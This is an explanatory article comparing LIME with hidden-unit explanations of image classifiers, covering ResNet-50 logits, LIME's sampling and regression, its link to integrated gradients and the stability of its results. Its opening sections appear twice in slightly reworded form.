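# LIME and hidden-unit explanations of image classifiers: what each reveals

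## What do LIME and hidden-unit explanations each set out to explain?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but there are millions and hardly any means much alone, so researchers in explainable AI build tools that describe a network's behaviour in terms a person can follow.

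One such tool is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It hides parts of one picture, records how the network's output changes, and scores each part accordingly, without examining the network's insides. For a hidden-unit explanation, a researcher picks one component between the network's input and output and tries to find out what in a picture makes it active. The two methods explain different things, although people describe the results of both as "what the network looks at".

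### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50, a widely studied convolutional network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a good worked example. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input is a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers.

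The first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 × 7 pixels. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats. Each filter produces a 112 × 112 grid of numbers, called a channel, so the layer produces 64 channels. The network then sets negative values to zero.

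Later layers do the same to the channels below them. As the grids shrink from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048, and each cell draws on a larger part of the photograph. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretability, describes how the early layers of such networks learn edges and simple textures and the later ones learn more complex features.

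The last steps are simple enough to write out. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the value of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ of the final 7 × 7 grid. The network averages each channel into one number $h_k$, multiplies it by a readout weight $w_{c,k}$ for class $c$, and sums over all 2,048 channels to get that class's logit $z_c$. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

$$h_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,h_k, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

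These formulas omit the bias, a small constant per class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set it to zero and found little or no effect on accuracy. The product $w_{c,k}h_k$ is the amount that unit $k$ adds to the logit of class $c$. The grid $A_k$, before averaging, is a rough map of where the unit's pattern occurs in the picture, as Zhou and colleagues interpret it.

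A class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, suggests thinking of the logits as the evidence for each class and of the probabilities as what follows from all the evidence together. Suppose there are only two classes, goldfinch with a logit of 5 and canary with a logit of 4. The goldfinch probability is 73%. If hiding a region that supported only canary lowers the canary logit to 2, the goldfinch probability rises to 95%, although the evidence for goldfinch has not changed. LIME in its original form explains probabilities, whereas work on hidden units often explains logits, and some disagreements between the two are probably due only to this difference.

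"Hidden unit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a single cell of a channel or the whole channel. Since one filter produces every cell of a channel, researchers usually treat the channel as the unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses the channel's mean as its single value for each image. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, this loses nothing that affects the output, since the network takes the same mean itself. In earlier layers, it discards the pattern's position, which the network still uses.

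A vision transformer computes its logits differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches (a 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels) and turn each into a vector. They add one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The layers then alternate between self-attention, in which every vector can take in information from all the others, and small networks, called MLPs, that process each vector separately. Self-attention can link opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional layer can combine only neighbouring cells. Only the class token's final state goes to the part that computes the logits. The last MLP neurons therefore affect the output only through their value at the class token, so explanations of these units have no map of positions to use.

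### Local or global, black box or white box

LIME and unit explanations are both post-hoc, meaning researchers apply them to a network after training. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* divides post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs (often called "black-box" access), so it works equally well on a neural network or a random forest. A model-specific method analyses the model's own parts ("white-box" access), and Molnar's example is the study of which images a neuron responds to most.

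A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one concerns a model's behaviour across many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that one does not give you the other, because features that matter globally may not matter for a particular picture, and vice versa. The term "global" is ambiguous for hidden units, however. Molnar uses it for methods that describe how inputs affect a model's predictions on average over a dataset. A unit explanation also covers a whole dataset, but it describes only one component out of thousands, and even a complete account of that component could reveal nothing about how the network classifies goldfinches.

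Whether an explanation is local or global is independent of whether it is black-box or white-box. A gradient map, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, is local and white-box. Permutation importance, which scrambles one input feature across a dataset and measures the extra error, is global and black-box. LIME (local, black-box) and unit explanations (global, white-box) differ in both scope and access, so when they give different results for the same classifier, it takes care to work out which difference is responsible.

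### Two questions and the differences between them

For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means showing how the parts of an input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, relate to the model's output. A LIME map is therefore meant to show which regions of an image raised the score for a particular class, so it depends on the class as well as the image. Their best-known picture shows a dog with a guitar. Google's Inception network gave it 32% for electric guitar, 24% for acoustic guitar and 21% for Labrador. LIME produced a separate map for each of the three, and the map for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard.

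A unit explanation, by contrast, describes what one part of the network responds to across many images. It can be a picture, a phrase, a formula or a logical rule. Descriptions in words have become common enough that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) unites 19 existing ways of evaluating unit explanations in one framework. Some units are hard to summarize, such as one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

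In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng set their own method against LIME and list three differences. The comparison is instructive because both methods fit a short weighted sum, and the equations look almost alike:

$$\text{LIME:}\quad p_c(\text{masked copy}) \approx \sum_j v_j\, z_j \qquad\qquad \text{Unit:}\quad h_k(x) \approx \sum_i u_i\, P(\text{concept}_i \mid x)$$

In LIME's sum, $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in the masked copy and 0 if it is grey. In the hidden-unit explanation's sum, $P(\text{concept}_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains a concept such as "dog" or "pet". This probability comes from human labels or from a second model that matches images to words.

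LIME approximates the network's final prediction, while Oikarinen and Weng's method approximates the activation of one hidden unit.

The data used for each fit reflects the scope of the explanation. LIME fits its weights to masked copies of a single photograph, so they hold only near that photograph. For a unit of an ImageNet network, Oikarinen and Weng fit their weights on 70% of the 50,000 validation photographs, then test the formula on photographs left out of the fit.

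The two kinds of explanation also use different terms. LIME's explanations consist of pieces of the input, such as "the patch at the upper left". Oikarinen and Weng's consist of named concepts, on average four or five per unit for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Neither set of terms comes from the network itself. Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs for readability, "regardless of the actual features used by the model", and they acknowledge that this limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can express that, because the tone covers the whole image. Named concepts are also limited, since a unit may respond to something for which the list has no word.

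Of the three, the difference in terms seems the hardest to remove. LIME's goal is easy to change, because the method accepts any function that returns a number, including a unit's activation. Its scope is harder to widen for images, because superpixels don't correspond from one image to the next. One can add up a word's weight over many documents, since "church" is the same word in each, but superpixel 12 of one photograph is unrelated to superpixel 12 of another. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested comparing superpixels by something like their colour histograms, but left the idea for later work.

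### Where, what, and whether it matters

A bird-species classifier correctly labels a photograph of a northern flicker (a North American woodpecker with black spots on its breast) standing on grass. Someone who says "the network used the head" or "the network used the grass" may be making any of three claims.

One claim, which LIME addresses directly, is about *where* the evidence lies, for example that the pixels of the head, or those of the lawn, raised the flicker score. Another is about *what* property of the region counted. The head contains a black eye, a red stripe and a bill of a certain shape, and the lawn is both green and finely textured. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, discuss an attribution map for this species. It marks the eye and the stripe on the head but doesn't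 show whether their colour, their shape or both were decisive. They add that such maps point to the head or upper body of almost any bird, so the location alone tells a user rather little.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares two face classifiers, one that detects pointy noses and one that detects big noses. Three gradient-based methods gave nearly the same map for both, highlighting a patch around the nose, although the two classifiers' outputs tend to move in opposite directions. LIME was not tested, but I see no reason it would distinguish them better, since its superpixels are coarser than pixels.

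## What do LIME and hidden-unit explanations each set out to explain?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but there are millions of them and hardly any means much alone. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build tools that describe a network's behaviour in terms a person can follow.

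*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME hides parts of one picture, records how the network's output changes, and uses those changes to score each part. It does this without examining the network's internal components. For a hidden-unit explanation, a researcher picks one of those components, between input and output, and tries to establish what in a picture makes it active. The two methods answer different questions, although people describe the results of both as "what the network looks at".

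### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a good worked example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this convolutional network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 × 7 pixels. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats. This produces a 112 × 112 grid of numbers, called a channel, for each of the 64 filters. Finally, the network sets negative values to zero.

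Later layers do the same to the channels below them. The grids shrink in stages to 7 × 7 while the number of channels grows to 2,048, and each cell draws on more and more of the photograph. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretability, describes how the early layers of such networks learn edges and simple textures and the later layers learn more complex features.

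The last steps are simple enough to write out. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the activation of channel $k$, the number it produces, at cell $(i,j)$ of the final 7 × 7 grid. The network averages each channel into one number $h_k$, multiplies it by a readout weight $w_{c,k}$ for class $c$, and sums over all 2,048 channels to get that class's score, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

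$$h_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,h_k, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

The bias, a constant for each class, is omitted here. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) sets it to zero and reports little or no effect on performance. The product $w_{c,k}h_k$ is the amount that unit $k$ adds to the logit of class $c$. Before averaging, the grid $A_k$ is a rough map of where the unit's pattern occurs in the picture, as Zhou and colleagues interpret it.

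A class's probability can change even when its logit does not. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, suggests thinking of the logits as the evidence for each class and of the probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. Suppose there are only two classes, goldfinch with a logit of 5 and canary with a logit of 4. The goldfinch probability is 73%. If hiding a region that supported only canary lowers the canary logit to 2, the goldfinch probability rises to 95%, although the evidence for goldfinch has not changed. LIME in its original form explains probabilities, whereas a unit's contribution is easiest to read at the logit, and this difference alone probably accounts for some disagreements between the two kinds of explanation.

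"Hidden unit" can mean a single cell of a channel or the whole channel. One filter produces every cell of a channel, so it is natural to treat the channel as the unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives each channel a single value per picture by taking its mean. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, this loses nothing that affects the output, because the network takes the same mean itself. In earlier layers, it discards the pattern's position, which the network still uses.

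A vision transformer computes its logits differently. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches (a 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels), turns each into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Its layers alternate between self-attention, in which every vector can take in information from all the others, and small networks called MLPs, which process each vector separately. Self-attention can link opposite corners of the picture from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells. The model computes the logits from the class token's final state alone. Neurons in the last MLP therefore affect the output only through their values at the class token, so there is no map of positions to use in explaining them.

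### Local or global, black box or white box

Both LIME and unit explanations are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a network after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* divides post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network or a random forest. A model-specific method analyses the model's parts, and one of Molnar's examples is studying which images a neuron responds to most. The first kind of access is commonly called "black-box" and the second "white-box".

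A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one concerns a model's behaviour across many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important globally may not matter for a particular picture, and vice versa. The word "global" is ambiguous for hidden units, though. Molnar uses it for methods that describe how inputs affect a model's predictions on average over a dataset. A unit explanation also covers a whole dataset, but it describes only one of thousands of components, so even a complete account of a single channel could reveal nothing about how the network classifies goldfinches.

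An explanation method's scope (local or global) is independent of its access to the model (white-box or black-box). A gradient map, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, is local and white-box. Permutation importance, which scrambles one input feature across a dataset and measures how much the error increases, is global and black-box. LIME is local and black-box, while unit explanations are global and white-box, so when their results differ for the same classifier, it takes some care to tell whether scope or access is responsible.

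### Two questions and the differences between them

For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means showing how the parts of an input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, relate to the model's output. A LIME map is therefore meant to show which regions raised the score for one class in one image. In one of their examples, Google's Inception network gave a single photograph 32% for electric guitar, 24% for acoustic guitar and 21% for Labrador. LIME produced a separate map for each class, and the map for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard.

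A unit explanation, by contrast, describes what one part of the network responds to across many images. The description can be a picture, a phrase, a formula or a logical rule. There are many ways to check such descriptions, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 existing methods under one framework. A unit may not have a simple description. For example, *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

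In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng set their own method against LIME and list three differences: goal, scope and input. The comparison is instructive because both methods fit a short weighted sum, and the equations look almost alike:

$$\text{LIME:}\quad p_c(\text{masked copy}) \approx \sum_j v_j\, z_j$$

$$\text{Unit:}\quad h_k(x) \approx \sum_i u_i\, P(\text{concept}_i \mid x)$$

In LIME's sum, $j$ runs over the superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in the masked copy and 0 if it is grey. In the sum for a unit, $P(\text{concept}_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains a concept such as "dog" or "pet". This probability comes from human labels or from a second model that matches images to words.

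LIME approximates the network's final prediction, while Oikarinen and Weng approximate the activation of one hidden unit.

The data used to fit each explanation reflects its scope. LIME fits its weights only to masked copies of a single photograph, so they hold only near that photograph. To explain a unit of an ImageNet network, Oikarinen and Weng fit their weights on 70% of the 50,000 validation photographs and score the resulting formula on photographs not used for fitting.

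LIME and hidden-unit explanations describe the input in different terms. LIME uses pieces of the picture called superpixels, such as the patch at the upper left. Oikarinen and Weng use named concepts, on average between four and five per unit for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Neither set of terms comes from the network itself. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's terms for readability, "regardless of the actual features used by the model". They acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can express that, because the tone is everywhere in the image. Named concepts have a similar weakness, since a unit may respond to something that the list has no word for.

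The difference in vocabulary seems the hardest to remove. LIME's goal is easy to change, because the method accepts any function that returns a number, such as a unit's activation. Widening its scope from one input to many is harder for images than for text. A word's weight can be added up over many documents because "church" is the same word in each, but superpixel 12 of one photograph is unrelated to superpixel 12 of the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by something like their colour histograms, but left the idea for later work.

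### Where, what, and whether it matters

A bird-species classifier correctly labels a photograph of a northern flicker (a North American woodpecker with a spotted breast) standing on grass. Someone who then says "the network used the head" or "the network used the grass" may be making any of three claims.

One claim is about *where* the evidence lies, for example that the pixels of the head, or those of the lawn, raised the flicker score. LIME addresses this claim directly. Another is about *what* property of the region counted. The head contains a black eye, a red stripe and a bill of a certain shape, and the lawn is green and finely textured. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) discuss an attribution map, a picture that scores each pixel by its contribution to the output, for this species.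 The map marks the eye and the stripe but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both were decisive. They add that such maps point to the head or upper body of almost any bird, so a user learns rather little from the location alone.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares two face classifiers, one that detects pointy noses and one that detects big noses. Three gradient-based methods highlighted the nose for both, although the classifiers are inversely related. The comparison did not include LIME, but there is little reason to expect LIME to distinguish them better, since its superpixels are coarser than pixels.

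Knowing the property can also help explain a mistake. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that labelled an ox "dalmatian"; the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A map of regions would presumably have marked the animal's hide without showing why it mattered.

Unit explanations suggest what visual features the classifier may have used as evidence. If a channel responds to red patches across thousands of pictures, red is a plausible part of the evidence for flicker. But that description doesn't show whether the channel was active on this photograph, or whether its readout weight for flicker is far from zero. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a follow-up to *Feature Visualization*, acknowledges that the earlier pictures of neurons didn't show how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Achtibat and colleagues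 likewise find that a picture can strongly activate a unit that is of little use to the prediction.

The remaining claim is about whether the network would decide differently without the feature, which a contribution alone does not show. Suppose the flicker logit is 9, the next species has 6, and the grass supplies 1 of the 9. With only these two species in play, removing the grass lowers the flicker probability from 95% to 88%. LIME would correctly count the grass as supporting evidence, but the label stays the same without it. Conversely, if the head and the spotted breast are each enough for the label, hiding either one alone changes little, but hiding both changes the label. Researchers test a hidden unit by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero and running the network again. This tests the effect of the grass only indirectly, because the grass may act through many channels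 at once.

Every such test has to define what it means to remove part of an image. LIME's original version replaces hidden superpixels with grey. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and they distinguish attribution from the causal effect of changing a feature by outside intervention. The distinction is less sharp for LIME than for gradient maps, because greying out the lawn does intervene on the network's input. But this measures the effect of replacing the lawn with grey, so anyone who wants to know whether the classifier would recognise the flicker on a beach should also try a photograph of one there.

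## How does LIME turn masked copies of an image into a map?

LIME's map shows the coefficients in its weighted sum. The software estimates them by hiding random combinations of superpixels, 1,000 combinations by default. The map's meaning therefore depends on how the software divides the image into superpixels, what it puts in place of the hidden ones, and which combinations it tries.

### The procedure and its default settings

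In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the image version of LIME with its default settings. The software first divides the image into superpixels using the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups pixels that cluster together. In their experiments, this produced an average of about 60 superpixels per image.

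The next step is to make the masked copies. For each copy, the software in effect tosses a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays visible. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. By default, a hidden superpixel takes on its own average colour, which removes texture and detail but keeps the general tone. If $x_m$ is the value of pixel $m$ in the original and $\bar{x}_m$ is its replacement, then copy $i$ has the pixel values

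$$x^{(i)}_m = z_{ij}\,x_m + (1-z_{ij})\,\bar{x}_m \qquad \text{for every pixel } m \text{ in superpixel } j.$$

The network classifies each copy and returns $f(x^{(i)})$, the probability of the class that the user wants explained.

Because the explanation is local, copies that resemble the original photograph count for more. If copy $i$ has $s_i$ of its $d$ superpixels hidden, its weight $\pi_i$ is

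$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s_i}{d}}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the cosine distance between the copy's list of ones and zeros and a list of all ones, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. The weight is 0.98 for a copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden, 0.50 for one with half hidden, and 0.02 for one with nine tenths hidden.

Finally, LIME fits the coefficients $v_j$ by weighted ridge regression, which means that it minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients:

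$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x^{(i)})-v_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}v_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}v_j^2.$$

The default penalty is $\lambda = 1$, which is small enough relative to 1,000 copies that Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their theory. The software then highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. It can also show the superpixels with the most negative coefficients, which lower the probability.

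Chaves gives an example in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*. InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, assigned a photograph a 36% probability of "lion". The three largest coefficients were 0.075, 0.067 and 0.053, so hiding the top superpixel lowers the fitted probability of "lion" by 7.5 percentage points. The constant $v_0$, which is the fitted probability for a copy with everything hidden, was −0.15. A probability can't be negative, so the fitted sum is wrong for that copy.

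The method that Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016 differs from these defaults. It fills hidden superpixels with grey, measures distance between the images themselves, and uses a procedure called Lasso to select a limited number of superpixels (ten in their image examples) before fitting the coefficients. It also draws the number of visible superpixels uniformly, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty, and this difference in sampling matters a good deal. Explaining one Inception prediction took them around ten minutes, whereas *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports 4.4 seconds on a modern graphics processor.

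A weighted sum can't represent a rule such as "the probability is high only if these three regions are all visible". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this form may exist where a network is highly non-linear, and they suggest reporting the quality of the fit alongside the explanation. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, replace the sum with a small decision tree, which can represent such rules. One of their trees gives "African chameleon" a probability of 99% if three particular superpixels are all visible. They also compare the two methods on a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave 48% for "table lamp" and 42% for "studio couch". LIME's fitted sums for the unmasked photograph were 63% and 68%, while the tree's fitted values were 43% and 47%. This comparison covers a single photograph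 and measures the fit only at the original image, not on masked copies.

### What the coefficients estimate

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph use different random copies, so they give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for any bounded function $f$, the coefficients converge in probability to fixed values as the number of copies grows. With enough copies, two runs will therefore very likely give nearly the same coefficients.

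The theorem is less useful for deciding how many copies are enough. The number it requires grows with $d^7$ and with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, and the second factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default bandwidth. In practice, the results stabilize with far fewer copies. Chaves ran the lion photograph through both the standard package and a separate implementation, and both ranked the same six superpixels highest, in the same order, with coefficients that differed by 7% to 18%. The seventh superpixel was different but was background in both cases.

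The exact formula for the limit is complicated, because the weights depend on the bandwidth. It becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large, so that every copy counts equally:

$$v_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

In words, the coefficient of a superpixel is twice the difference between the average output over copies in which it is visible and the average over all copies. Since the superpixel is visible in half the copies, this equals the average output with it visible minus the average with it hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the formula also makes LIME linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations.

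Suppose a photograph of a northern flicker has just two superpixels, the bird's head and the grass. The flicker probability is 0.9 with both visible, 0.7 with only the head, and 0.1 with only the grass or with neither. The average over all four copies is 0.45. Copies with the head visible average 0.8, so the head's coefficient is 2 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.7. Copies with the grass visible average 0.5, so the grass's coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.1. Hiding only the grass in the original photograph would lower the probability by 0.2. LIME's coefficient is smaller because it also averages over copies with the head hidden, where the grass makes no difference.

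### Shape detectors and linear models

It makes sense to test LIME on functions whose correct explanation is obvious before trusting it on a deep network. Garreau and Mardaoui tested it on a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. They used greyscale images and replaced hidden superpixels with black, so hiding any part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

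Suppose the image contains the shape and the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels. The detector returns 1 only if all $p$ are visible, which happens in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the copies. Among the copies in which one particular piece is visible, the other $p-1$ must be visible as well, which happens in a fraction $1/2^{p-1}$. The large-bandwidth formula then gives each piece the coefficient

$$v_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

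| Superpixels that contain part of the shape | Average output over all copies | Average output with one piece visible | Coefficient of each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Every superpixel that contains no part of the shape gets a coefficient of zero, because hiding it doesn't change the average. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 masked copies and found coefficients close to these predictions. They find this reassuring because only the relevant superpixels get nonzero coefficients, and those coefficients are equal.

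The total credit across the shape's $p$ superpixels is $p/2^{p-1}$, which is 1 for one or two superpixels, 3/4 for three and about 0.02 for ten. A shape that entirely determines the output can therefore almost vanish from the map if the segmentation cuts it into many pieces. The size of each piece doesn't affect its coefficient, so if even a sliver of the shape falls into a neighbouring superpixel, the main superpixel's coefficient drops from 1 to 1/2 and the neighbour's rises from 0 to 1/2.

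Under this formula, different rules can produce the same map. Suppose a function returns 1 if *either* of two superpixels is visible. Its average is 3/4 over all copies and 1 over the copies where a given one of the two is visible, so each superpixel gets 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/2. A detector that needs *both* gives the same result. Only the constant $v_0$ differs (1/4 for "either" and −1/4 for "both"), and the map doesn't show it. So a user who sees two regions highlighted equally can't tell whether the classifier would keep its answer if one were missing.

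For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_m$ by a constant $a_m$ and adds up the results, Garreau and Mardaoui found a limit that holds at any bandwidth:

$$v_j=\sum_{m \in \text{superpixel } j} a_m\,(x_m-\bar{x}_m).$$

A superpixel's coefficient depends on how far its pixels are from their replacement. In one test, the constants $a_m$ were largest in the lower right corner of the image, but the superpixel there was entirely black, so it received a coefficient of zero when black was the replacement.

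With mean-colour replacement, if $a_m$ is the same for every pixel in a superpixel, the differences from the mean cancel and the coefficient is zero, however bright the superpixel is and however much it adds to the output. So under the default settings, a model that responds only to the average brightness of a patch would get an empty map. Deep networks aren't linear, but the same thing happens to them whenever a hidden superpixel looks much like the visible one.

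### The link to integrated gradients

The linear result suggests a shortcut. If a network is smooth enough to behave almost linearly between the photograph and its fully masked version, it should be possible to predict LIME's coefficients from gradients, without any masked copies. The gradient at the original photograph alone is unreliable, because the output may hardly respond to small changes when a network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore averaged the gradient along the straight path from the photograph to its replacement:

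$$v_j \approx \sum_{m \in \text{superpixel } j}(x_m-\bar{x}_m)\,g_m, \qquad g_m=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha\bar{x}\big)}{\partial x_m}\,d\alpha.$$

Each term in the sum is the score that integrated gradients, an existing white-box method, gives to a pixel. LIME's map should therefore resemble an integrated-gradients map summed over each superpixel.

They tested this on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 larger ones from the ImageNet challenge. For each photograph, they listed the highest-scoring superpixels under each method, then divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

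| Network | Layers | Photographs | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hidden-layer network | 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | 4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Medium convolutional network | 8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Larger convolutional network | 12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
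| InceptionV3 | 159 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With 60 superpixels, a random choice of five would score about 0.05. Even InceptionV3's score of 0.35 is far above chance, but it means the two lists share only two or three of their five superpixels. The coefficient values agreed much less than the lists did. Overlap falls as the networks get deeper, but the biggest drop comes where the photographs also change, so depth may not be the only reason.

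The gradient version needs only 20 evaluations of the network, compared with 1,000 for LIME, so it is an attractive substitute for small, smooth networks. For InceptionV3, the two methods give different explanations, and Garreau and Mardaoui didn't test which is better. The methods no longer correspond for models such as random forests, whose output changes in steps. The gradient of these models is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients give no explanation, while LIME works as usual.

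### How much the random copies matter

All of these results assume a given segmentation, replacement and sampling scheme. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Reporting them makes sense for LIME because each choice can change which superpixels appear on the map.

On ordinary photographs, the random seed causes the least trouble. Lindl and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet photographs ten times each, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the random copies. With default LIME, the runs' agreement on the order of the ten strongest superpixels was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order).

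Agreement between runs can be much lower. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. With quickshift superpixels, the average rank correlation between runs was only 0.432. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Telnoff and colleagues replaced masked superpixels with black, used a different weighting, and ranked every superpixel, including the many that hardly matter and whose order is mostly noise. Still, a user who ran LIME once on one of these documents would have little reason to rely on the order of the regions.

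More copies reduce this noise, but LIME will still rarely draw copies that are close to the original image. With 50 superpixels, each with an even chance of being hidden, about 97% of copies have between 18 and 32 visible. Only about one in 84,000 has 40 or more, so a run of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The weights can't correct for this, because they apply only to the copies LIME has drawn. In practice, the "local" explanation describes how the network behaves on photographs that are about half hidden.

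*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing an image into more superpixels can make LIME's map less informative. ResNet-50 recognised a hyena in one photograph with 99.5% probability. With 50 superpixels, the half-hidden copies still produced a range of outputs, and the map picked out part of the image. As the number of superpixels rose to 200, the outputs moved closer together, and the coefficients became small and nearly equal. This is probably partly because LIME explains a class's probability, which can stay close to zero while its logit varies a lot.

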